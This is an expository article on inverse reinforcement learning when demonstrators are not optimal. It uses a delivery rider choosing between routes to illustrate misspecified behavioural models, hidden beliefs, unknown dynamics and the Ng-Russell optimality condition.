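# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations that are not optimal

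## The inverse problem and its usual assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. IRL represents the agent's wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in it, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that the two fields began separately but have arrived at much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is by Barnes and colleagues (2024), who fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery.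 Recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour supplies the data, acts optimally or nearly so. This is often false because people make mistakes and decide with limited information and reasoning ability, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A method that treats a mistake as a deliberate choice will infer a preference the demonstrator doesn't have. How much harm this does depends on where the assumption enters the inference, which is easiest to see from the forward problem.

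### From reward to behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities are also called the environment model. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

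A small example makes these terms concrete. A delivery rider stands at a depot with one parcel and two ways to the customer. Route A crosses a market and takes 10 minutes. Route B follows the main road and takes 14. The depot is the state, the two routes are the actions, and either route leads with certainty to the customer's door, where the episode ends. The reward is minus the minutes, and minus a further amount w if the route crosses the market:

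R(A) = −10 − w  
R(B) = −14

The number w measures, in minutes, how much the rider minds the market. With w = 3, she would accept up to three extra minutes to avoid it. Her true w is 0, so she does not mind it. An observer who watches her ride knows the travel times and the form of the reward, but not w.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The rider has only one decision to make, so her whole policy comes down to a single number p, the probability that she takes A. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

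G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value. The rider's episodes hold one step each, so discounting does not touch them. Because chance may play a part in the policy, the environment or both, one compares policies by their expected return, J(π). For the rider this is

J = p(−10 − w) + (1 − p)(−14) = −14 + (4 − w)p.

At her true w of 0, always taking A earns −10, always taking B earns −14, and tossing a coin earns −12. A is the better route for every w below 4, B is better for every w above 4, and the two tie at w = 4. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) define the suboptimality gap as the difference between the best attainable return and a policy's return. Here the gap is 2 minutes for a rider who tosses a coin and 4 minutes for one who always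 takes B.

A policy can earn the highest expected return and still prescribe bad actions in states that it never reaches. Skalse and Abate therefore call a policy optimal only if it takes only optimal actions in every state, including those it never reaches. The two definitions agree in the rider's one-state world, but a recording of a longer task contains no data on states that the demonstrator did not visit.

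Longer tasks also need a way to score a single action together with what follows from it. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. An asterisk marks the best case: Q\*(s, a) is the return from action a when all later decisions are optimal, and V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) that any action offers. For the rider nothing follows the choice of route, so Q\* equals the reward itself. For a student who spends the evening on revision, the immediate reward may be negative while Q\* is high, because of the exam. This matters for inference. A sensible agent's actions follow Q\*, not R, so an observer has to work out which part of an action's appeal lies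 in the action and which part in its consequences.

The last definition is the occupancy measure, the normalised discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. Kim and colleagues write it as

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{(sₜ, aₜ) = (s, a)} ],

where the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is at that pair at step t and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to one. In the rider's single-step episodes no such factor is necessary, and the occupancy measure is just the share of trips on each route, p and 1 − p. Its use lies in pulling behaviour and wants apart. Expected return is, up to a constant factor, the sum of d^π(s, a)R(s, a) over all pairs. The first term in each product depends on conduct and the environment alone, and the second on preference alone. An observer can estimate the first from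 recordings and must infer the second.

### From behaviour to reward

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour. IRL can then be viewed as the inverse of that mapping. The inverse is not unique. An optimal rider takes route A for every w below 4, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

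Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, informally posed the problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated the problem so that the sensory inputs are included only "if needed" and the model only "if available".

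In both versions, the unknown is the reward that the agent is optimising, meaning what the agent is trying to achieve, whether or not it succeeds. A chess player who blunders away her queen is still playing to win, so "winning" is the right answer to Russell's question about her, even though the recorded game is far from optimal. Calling every recorded trajectory optimal is a much stronger claim, because it means that no better action existed at any recorded step. If an agent who blunders did not count as optimising anything, the question would have no answer for almost any human, yet Ng and Russell, as quoted by Rawat and Rust, gave modelling human and animal learning as one of their two reasons for studying it.

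The first algorithms introduced the stronger assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the task in its abstract as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", and begins by characterising all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Two of its three algorithms require the demonstrator's entire policy. The third works from a finite set of trajectories, which the abstract rightly calls the more realistic case.

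Later definitions differ on whether they assume an optimal demonstrator. In their survey, Arora and Doshi (2018) define IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, with no mention of optimality. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL for the AI Alignment Forum, start from an optimal policy and then add that researchers usually allow for some noise. Kim and colleagues (2026) still describe a single optimal demonstrator as the typical assumption, but object that the data often come from several imperfect ones, such as the human raters who supply training data for language models or robot operators of uneven skill.

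### Copying a performer and learning what someone wants

Whether a wrong reward function does damage depends on why the observer wants it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two main motives. The first is imitation, as when an engineer has recordings of a skilled driver or pilot and wants a machine that performs as well. The reward function then need not match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as the machine performs. The second is to find out what the demonstrator wants, in which case the reward function is itself the result.

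Many imitators copy the policy directly, but inferring the reward can be worthwhile because a reward can remain useful after a change that makes a policy fail. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant. After the experimenters disabled two of its legs, an ant trained by an imitation method whose learned signal was tied to the original body failed completely. With a reward function designed to carry over to new conditions, the ant developed a new crawling gait. Getting the reward right therefore has some importance even for imitation, and it matters more when the conditions of use differ more from those in which the demonstrations were recorded.

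Suppose that the observer sees the rider take route A day after day and settles on w = 3, when the true value is 0. The error does not matter to someone who only wants to reproduce her deliveries, because A is the best route for both values. Then the city opens route C, which goes round the market in 12 minutes. Under the observer's estimate, A is worth −13 and C is worth −12, so a navigation app built on it recommends C. The rider does not mind the market, so she loses two minutes each time she follows the advice. Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind for the behavioural models in common use. The ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the observer learned the reward, but the learned reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new environment.

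Economists have the second purpose when they ask how people would fare under an untried policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little for past data to be much help in predicting the effect of a cut. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) recovered car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and computed what would happen under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The conclusion about citizens' welfare depends entirely on the recovered preferences, so if those are wrong, it is wrong too, even if the model fits the old data well.

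This kind of error is also hard to notice. Steinhardt and Evans stress that no one ever observes human values directly, so an engineer can't check inferred values as they could check an imitation against the original performance. In their example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets some detail of her plan wrong may well score lower. Selecting models by predictive accuracy would then favour the one that is more wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans raise the point because Russell, among others, has proposed IRL as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values, which requires more than accurate forecasts of behaviour.

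### The behavioural model

To get from conduct to reward at all, an observer has to assume something about how the one produces the other. The name for this assumption is the behavioural model. In the notation of Skalse and Abate it is a function f that takes a reward function and returns behaviour, usually in the form of a policy. A second function, g, stands for the way in which the demonstrator really turns wants into behaviour. If her true reward function is R\*, the data show g(R\*). The algorithm does not know g. It assumes f, and settles on some reward function R′ for which

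f(R′) = g(R\*).

If f and g are the same function, R′ is either the true reward function or another that produces the same behaviour. If they differ, the model is misspecified, and R′ can be wrong even if it reproduces the behaviour perfectly. The equation describes what an algorithm learns from unlimited data, so recording more trips does not correct a wrong f.

One choice of f is optimality, under which the demonstrator's policy earns the highest expected return available. Another is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones still occur. A third is maximal causal entropy, under which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Skalse and Abate write that most IRL algorithms use one of these three models, all of which they consider far too simple for human beings. They cite Orsini and colleagues (2021),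 who found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard assumptions. In the 2024 paper, they add that a complete model of how people turn preferences into actions would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. In practice, then, f is always wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors in f lead to large errors in the reward.

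Suppose the rider takes B one morning. Under the optimality model, this is evidence that her dislike of the market outweighs the lost time. Under Boltzmann rationality, the choice may be a slip, and it is weak evidence compared with many mornings on A. If she believed the market was closed to bicycles, the observer can learn nothing about w from the trip.

Economists offer another reading, in which the rider made no mistake. In dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent is optimal but sees part of the situation that the observer does not, so her choices look random only to the observer. The rider might look at the crowd each morning and, if it is unusually thick, take the main road. If these hidden influences have a suitable distribution, the theory gives her two routes the same choice probabilities as Boltzmann rationality does. The observer would then estimate the same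 w under either theory, and could not tell from any number of recorded trips whether the rider sometimes wastes four minutes or always chooses well.

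## Recording behaviour, sensory inputs and the environment

A record of what the rider could see each morning might show whether she wasted four minutes or chose well. Russell's formulation of the problem uses such records of sensory inputs, along with records of her behaviour and a model of the environment. Most observers have only some of this information and fill the gaps with assumptions, which can distort the inferred reward.

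### Behaviour

The most complete record of behaviour is the whole policy, which gives the probability of every action in every state. If the demonstrator is a computer program, an engineer may be able to read the policy directly from it. If the demonstrator is a person, the observer has to estimate the policy from trajectories by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. If the rider takes B on all ten trips, the estimated probability of A is zero, but a rider who takes A one time in ten would also have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of taking B on all ten. Counting gives no estimate for states the rider never visits.

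Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, show that an observer does not need to know what a demonstrator would do in states she never visits. They assume that the demonstrator is optimal and study the feasible reward set, which contains all reward functions compatible with her behaviour and the stated assumptions. Earlier work included a reward function only if it made her policy optimal in every state, and that set cannot be computed without data on every state, however long the recording. Lazzati and colleagues require only that her policy earn the highest expected return from the starting distribution, so their definition does not depend on her policy in states she never reaches.

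Trajectories may also be too short. Steinhardt and Evans observe that internet services hold brief snapshots of many people but few long records of any one person. They compare this to election polls that question different voters each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2%, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% did and 4% left. Similarly, two people who act differently at noon may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Longer logs also have gaps. A student's browser history may cover months of reading course notes but not the exam that made the reading worthwhile. Rohin Shah, who edited the series the essay appears in, notes that the shortage of long records would not matter to someone who had the entire policy.

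Some recordings contain states but no actions. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) starts from such data, on the grounds that actions are sometimes hard or impossible to observe. If each action leads to a different next state, the observer can infer the actions from the states. A satellite track of the rider's bicycle is enough to identify her route, but not to establish that she chose it, since a police officer may have waved her onto the main road. Steinhardt and Evans warn that in such a case, an observer who wrongly believes that an action was available may infer that the agent places a high value on avoiding it.

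Video is harder still to interpret. Another example uses film of two pilots in a cockpit, where the frames skip forward in time and an action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is an action that reveals anything about his values. An engineer who uses a ready-made action classifier accepts its classification, perhaps without noticing, and the IRL algorithm can't correct a mistake because it has no data on the mental processes behind the blow. Logs of computer use avoid much of this problem because they record the page on the screen and the click separately, but they leave out people who seldom use computers and contain little about preferences over physical activities.

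### When the demonstrator knows less

The second input is what the demonstrator could sense or otherwise knew. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk instead of a drink. Someone else may take a drug that is widely known not to work because they believe it works, because they picked up the wrong pill, or because they want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Forgetting causes similar errors. If a person keeps losing their passwords, an algorithm might infer from their keystrokes that they intend to keep resetting them.

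Now suppose that the rider is new in town and has never learned of route A. She takes B ten times out of ten. An observer who assumes that she knows both routes and chooses optimally reasons that B must be at least as good for her as A:

−14 ≥ −10 − w, so w ≥ 4.

Her true w is 0. If the observer has recorded that B was the only route she knew, the observer has no reason to compare it with A. She would take B whatever her w, so ten trips on B have probability 1 for every value of w, and the observer learns nothing about w from them.

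An observer may also be unsure whether she knows A. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she does, and that w is equally likely to be 0 or 6. If w is 6, an optimal rider takes B either way. If w is 0, she takes B only if she does not know A, which has a 10% chance. After the first trip on B, the probability that w is 6 rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. With a 50% chance that she knows A, it rises only to 67%. Another hundred trips on B would not change either figure. The error can also perpetuate itself, because a navigation app built on w ≥ 4 would not suggest A, so she never finds out about it.

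Information usually comes in degrees. The standard way to represent this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and a probability O(o | s) of receiving observation o in state s. The agent does not see the state itself. Instead she has a belief state b, which gives the probability of each state in light of everything she has observed and done so far. After action a and a new observation o, she updates it:

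b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum over the old states s predicts the next state from the old belief. The factor O weights each prediction by how well it fits the new observation, and ∝ means that she rescales the results to add up to one. Her policy now depends on her belief instead of the state.

Suppose the rider has learned of route A, but the city closes the market street on half of all days. On those days she would have to turn back, and the trip would take 24 minutes. From the depot she sees what looks like a barrier on 80% of closed days and, because of parked vans, on 20% of open ones. When she sees it, she puts the probability that the street is closed at 0.8 and expects A to take 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 10 = 21.2 minutes, so she takes B. When she doesn't, the probability is 0.2 and the expected time is 12.8 minutes, so she takes A. Her w is 0 and she makes the best choice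 given what she sees, yet she rides B on one open day in five. An observer who knows that the street was open, but has no record of the van, would conclude that she wasted four minutes.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

An observer who has no record of the demonstrator's beliefs can try to infer them along with the reward. According to the overview in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), Choi and Kim's (2011) method instead starts from pairs of beliefs and actions and checks whether each action is the best one given the belief. Neuroscientists who study animals have no such pairs, so researchers developed inverse rational control for them. An early version, in *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), dealt with foraging and discrete states. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended it to continuous movement in *Inverse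 Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They assume that an animal is rational but not necessarily optimal, because it takes the actions with the highest expected reward according to its own internal model of the world, which may be wrong.

The researchers define a family of POMDPs that share a structure but differ in their parameters, θ, which describe what the agent finds rewarding, how it believes its movements work and how noisy its senses are. They then train neural networks to act well for every θ in the family. Each training episode uses a new θ, which the networks receive as input along with the agent's current belief. This produces, in effect, a population of agents, each nearly optimal for the task as its own θ describes it.

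The next step is to find the member of this population that most resembles the animal. The recording contains the true states and the actions, but not what the animal sensed. The algorithm starts from a guess at θ, draws 50 possible sequences of sensory observations that fit the recording under that guess, and computes the beliefs to which each sequence would have led. It then adjusts θ to increase

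Σ [ log O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) ],

summed over time steps and sampled sequences. The first term is larger when the sampled observations are more plausible, and the second when an agent with those beliefs would be more likely to act as the animal did. The algorithm repeats the sampling and the adjustment until θ settles. A separate set of numbers, φ, describes how the environment really works. The experimenter knows φ, and any difference between φ and the matching part of θ is an error in the animal's picture of the world.

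Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a task from virtual-reality experiments. A "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to the spot. The moving texture of the ground gives the agent a sense of its speed but provides no landmarks, so it has to work out its position by adding up noisy estimates of its motion. An agent that overestimates its speed will stop short, and an observer who assumed the agent's beliefs were correct would mistake the stopping place for a preference.

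From 500 simulated trials of about 5 to 15 time points each, the method recovered values close to the true θ. In an earlier paper of the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) also found that the estimated beliefs of a simulated agent closely matched its actual beliefs during a trial. These tests favoured the method because the agents came from the same family that the algorithm searches, and so were rational by construction. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit to a real animal would not prove that the animal belongs to that family. They also write that inferring both the rewards and the believed dynamics is generally an ill-posed problem, solvable only with a sufficiently constrained model.

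The learned reward also depends on what the observer assumes about the agent's sensors. In a related setting, where people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating them, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) examines how errors in the observation and transition models distort the reconstructed beliefs and therefore the learned reward. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* requires no knowledge of the decision maker's observation probabilities, but it applies only to stopping problems, in which the agent chooses when to stop gathering information and decide.

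### When the demonstrator knows more

Dynamic discrete choice deals with the opposite case, in which the demonstrator sees more than the observer. Rawat and Rust trace the approach to an awkward property of optimal policies. Ties aside, an optimal agent always takes the same action in the same state. Real people in the same recorded state do different things, which a strict optimality model cannot explain. Rust (1987) divided the state into a part s that the observer records and a part ε that only the agent sees. The hidden part holds one number for each action, and the agent receives R(s, a) + ε(a). She then takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), without fail. If the hidden numbers are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with spread σ, the observer sees her choose with probabilities

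π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ).

For the rider, let ε be the day's conditions on each route, in minutes, and let σ be 2. With w = 0, she takes A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. On the other 12% of mornings, conditions favour B by more than four minutes, so she is right to take it.

A rider who simply makes Boltzmann-rational slips could produce the same 88%. In longer tasks the two explanations can come apart, because someone who will see tomorrow's conditions before choosing has more to look forward to. Before she sees the day's conditions, the informed rider's expected return is

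σ log(e^(−10/σ) + e^(−14/σ)) ≈ −9.75,

against −10 if she had to commit to A in advance. The freedom to switch is worth a quarter of a minute to her. A rider whose switches are slips gains nothing from them. According to Rawat and Rust, the Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007 leaves this gain out of the agent's planning, and so treats random choice as an optimisation error. Maximum causal entropy IRL includes an equivalent term, which makes it nearly identical to the economists' model.

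In its standard form, the economic reading assumes that today's hidden conditions have no bearing on tomorrow's once the recorded state is given. A market that stays crowded all summer violates this assumption if the crowding is not recorded. Methods that allow for lasting hidden conditions exist but need much more computation. The economic reading also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people are perfect optimisers, since a program can beat any human at chess or Go. They report that there is little work on distinguishing a failure to optimise from a false belief.

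### The environment model

The third input is knowledge of what each action leads to. Sometimes this knowledge is at hand, as with the rules of a game or a good driving simulator. Otherwise the observer can estimate the transition probabilities by counting:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

Here N(s, a) is the number of times that action a occurs in state s in the data, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of times that s′ follows. If N(s, a) is zero, there is no estimate. In the offline setting, the observer has a fixed data set and cannot run further trials, so these gaps are permanent. The observer learns from ten trips on B that B takes 14 minutes, but learns nothing about A. If A takes t minutes and the rider knows this, the earlier inequality becomes w ≥ 14 − t, which excludes no value of w if the observer does not know t.

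Lazzati and colleagues handle gaps in the data by considering every environment model that agrees with the data that exist. They compute two sets of reward functions. The inner set contains those that make the demonstrator optimal under all of these models, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two. If the only data come from a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, the inner set is of little use, because every reward function in it gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative.

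The student who spends the evening revising shows why. If the data contain no evening on which she watches a film instead, the observer can't rule out that she would pass the exam after the film too. In that case, revising is optimal only if she enjoys it at least as much as the film. The inner set therefore excludes every reward function on which revising is less pleasant than the film, including the true one. Lazzati and colleagues call this "a bitter lesson", because IRL then comes close to copying the policy. They propose adding a second data set from someone who explores more, such as a classmate who watched the film and failed. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) adds a second data set for the same reason. In the rider's case, a few trips on A by another courier would supply the missing travel time.

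Other methods, called model-free, do not need an explicit model of the environment. They use the next state recorded in the data and rely on a large number of recorded transitions to approximate the average that a model-based method computes over P(s′ | s, a). Rawat and Rust give the example of Lee and colleagues (2026), who studied readers of serial fiction deciding whether to continue to the next episode. It is unclear how to specify a reader's beliefs about the next episode, but the episodes themselves are recorded.

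Such a method still assumes that the reader's expectations match the real probabilities, because it uses what happened next in place of what the reader expected to happen. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust consider it a strong one that may well be false. They add that one still needs a model to predict what people would do if the environment's dynamics changed.

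### The dynamics the demonstrator believes in

People act on the dynamics they believe in, so even a perfect model of the environment may be the wrong one for inferring their goals. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, cite evidence that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. A tennis player who misjudges how the ball moves may hit it into the net, and an observer who assumes the player knows the physics could conclude that she was aiming for the net.

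Counting transitions will not reveal such beliefs, because the data record what followed each action and not what the person expected to follow. Reddy and colleagues infer the beliefs from the actions. They first collect demonstrations on tasks whose rewards they know, such as reaching a marked place. They assume that the person's choices are close to optimal under some believed transition probabilities T, which replace P in the Q-function, and they search for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable. They then hold T fixed and infer the rewards in new tasks, so they never have to infer T and R at the same time.

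A single training task is not enough to identify T. If the person always steers for the same flag, their behaviour fits a T in which every action leads straight to the flag and none is a mistake. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals and require the same T to explain them all. They also try restricting T to outcomes that some available action could actually produce. In a simulated grid world, a standard IRL algorithm that assumed misguided demonstrators had correct beliefs failed to learn their rewards. The same algorithm learned them accurately when it used the estimated T. Another method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach.

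The researchers also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the estimated T corresponded to a slower game than the real one. The researchers then added software that replaced each command with the one whose real effect came closest to what the player seemed to expect. The rate of successful landings rose significantly, and players' average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the estimated beliefs were right. The human study did not test whether the method could infer rewards. The method also assumes that beliefs stay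 constant, and for continuous tasks the researchers described them with at most seven numbers.

Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, also started with a known reward. They studied professional tennis players, set the reward at 1 for winning a game on serve and 0 for losing it, and inferred what the players believed about the effect of serving in each direction. They attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs.

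When rewards and beliefs are both unknown, behaviour contains too little information to determine them both. In a world with ten states and two actions, a policy has ten free numbers, while the transition probabilities alone fill a table with 200 entries. Suppose the rider does know of route A but thinks it takes 16 minutes. With w = 0, she values A at −16 and B at −14. A rider who knows that A takes 10 minutes and has w = 6 assigns exactly the same values. The two riders will behave alike on every trip under any behavioural model in which choices depend only on these values. The observer could tell them apart by asking the rider how long she thinks route A takes.

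## What it means to treat every trajectory as optimal

Even if the observer learns that the rider knows both routes and their travel times, the observer still has to say how her w leads to her choice of route. The oldest answer is that she always takes the best one. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) date the inverse problem to 1964, when Kalman posed it for control systems, and credit Ng and Russell with the first version for MDPs. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from an exact test of whether a reward function makes a given policy optimal. Much of the trouble with imperfect demonstrators comes from that starting point.

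### The optimality condition

The test applies to an MDP with finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state, so the reward function is a column of numbers R with one entry per state. Let a₁ be the action that the policy takes in each state, which can differ between states. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under a₁, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, and let P_a be the same table for some other action a.

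The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

V = R + γP₁V.

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP₁)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and so

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The inverse equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The occupancy measure uses the same discounted counts, multiplied by (1 − γ).

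The policy is optimal if and only if no state offers another action with a higher Q-value. For every state s and every alternative a, this means

R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁)V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′).

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, goes through the remaining steps. R(s) is the same on both sides and drops out, and so does the factor γ, which leaves P₁V ≥ P_aV in every row. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition in the form in which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents it:

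(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. R gives the reward in each state, and multiplying it by the inverse gives the long-run value of starting in each state. Multiplying that by P₁ − P_a gives the difference in expected next-state value between the observed action and the alternative. Row s, multiplied by γ, is therefore the value the demonstrator would lose by taking a once in state s and then returning to her usual policy.

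To apply the condition to the rider, put her rewards on places instead of actions: 0 at the depot, −10 − w on the market street, −14 on the main road, and 0 at the customer's door, where she stays. If her policy is to take A, the depot row of P₁ has a 1 under the market street, and the same row for B has a 1 under the main road. The condition for that row is

(−10 − w) − (−14) ≥ 0, so w ≤ 4.

Everywhere else, both actions lead to the same next place, so the condition is 0 ≥ 0. If her policy is to take B, the signs swap and the condition becomes w ≥ 4.

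### Too many solutions

The zero reward fits any behaviour because setting R = 0 makes the left side of the condition zero whatever the policy. A constant reward also satisfies the condition, because each row of P₁ and of P_a sums to one, so the constant cancels in their difference. Martin adds in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that R and 5R always make the same policies optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

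Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and deal with it by adding a rule for choosing among the solutions. Because the condition is linear in R, they can write the choice as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It maximises

Σ min [ (P₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ] − λ Σ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and a cap on the size of each R(s). Both sums run over states, the minimum is over the alternative actions, and P₁(s) stands for row s of P₁. The first part favours rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin. This excludes the zero reward unless nothing else does better, and the cap stops the margin from growing without limit. The second part favours small rewards. With a larger λ, more states end up with a reward of exactly zero, so the solution is simpler.

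Both preferences are heuristics, and the rider's case shows how much they can affect the estimate. Suppose the observer allows any w from 0 to 10. If the rider takes A on every trip, the margin is 4 − w, and the program picks w = 0. That happens to be correct, but the program would also pick 0 for a rider whose w is 3. If she takes B on every trip, the margin is w − 4. The program then picks w = 10, the highest value allowed, if λ is below 1, and w = 4 if λ is above 1, so the observer learns little about her from either value.

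*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) sorts current methods by how they use the feasible reward set when there is no further data. "Best-case" methods pick a reward function from the set arbitrarily and use the corresponding policy. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy that minimises the largest suboptimality gap over the set. "On-average" methods start from a prior distribution over rewards and minimise the expected gap.

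The difference can affect which route a method chooses when the available routes change. Suppose roadworks close route A, and the city opens route D, which also crosses the market and takes 11 minutes. If all the recorded trips were on A, every w from 0 to 4 is feasible. D is better than B for any w below 3. A best-case method that had settled on w = 3.5 would send the rider along B. A worst-case method chooses D, because the most she could lose is 1 minute on D, if w is 4, and 3 minutes on B, if w is 0. An on-average method that treats all values from 0 to 4 as equally likely also chooses D.

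### Optimal policies and lucky trips

The condition concerns policies, but an observer usually has trajectories, and in a random environment a trajectory's outcome can be a poor guide to whether the policy behind it was optimal. Suppose that a lorry blocks the market street without warning on one morning in ten, and A then takes 30 minutes instead of 10. On average A takes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 minutes, still two fewer than B, so a rider with w = 0 should always take it, even though one trip in ten will take more than twice as long as B. A colleague of hers prefers an alley that takes 8 minutes if its gate is open and 26 if it is locked, which it is half the time. He averages 17 minutes, but half of his trips are faster than any of hers, so an observer who kept only the fastest trips as demonstrations would keep his.

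Calling a trajectory optimal should therefore mean that each action was the best available given what the demonstrator could know, regardless of the outcome. A trajectory can be optimal in this sense even if the policy behind it is not. A rider who chooses by coin toss each morning has a one in eight chance of taking A, the better option, three times in a row. An odd-looking step may also result from chance rather than choice. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on a grid where 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction, so the demonstrator's path would have wandered even though her policy was optimal by construction.

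### Seven trips on A and three on B

In the simple version, with route A open and no lorry, the observer has a record of ten trips, seven on A and three on B. The rider's true w is still 0, so the trips on B were mistakes that each lost her four minutes, an average of 1.2 minutes per trip across all ten.

If every trip is optimal, each trip on A requires w ≤ 4 and each trip on B requires w ≥ 4. Both hold only if w is exactly 4, where the routes tie. If all ten trips had been on A, every w up to 4 would have remained feasible, including the true one. The three mistaken trips on B reduce the feasible set to a single wrong value, and an observer who measured certainty by the size of the set would be very confident in it.

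The proportions of A and B trips make no difference. A rider who took A 999 times and B once would also get w = 4, though her average loss would be less than a second per trip. Because a single bad trip counts as much as any number of good ones, a nearly optimal demonstrator can lead to the same error as one who is often wrong.

When route D replaces A, a planner that uses w = 4 values D at −15 and B at −14, so it rejects the new route. The rider would have been happy with D, and she loses three minutes on every trip. Best-case, worst-case and on-average methods now all give the same result, because only one w remains.

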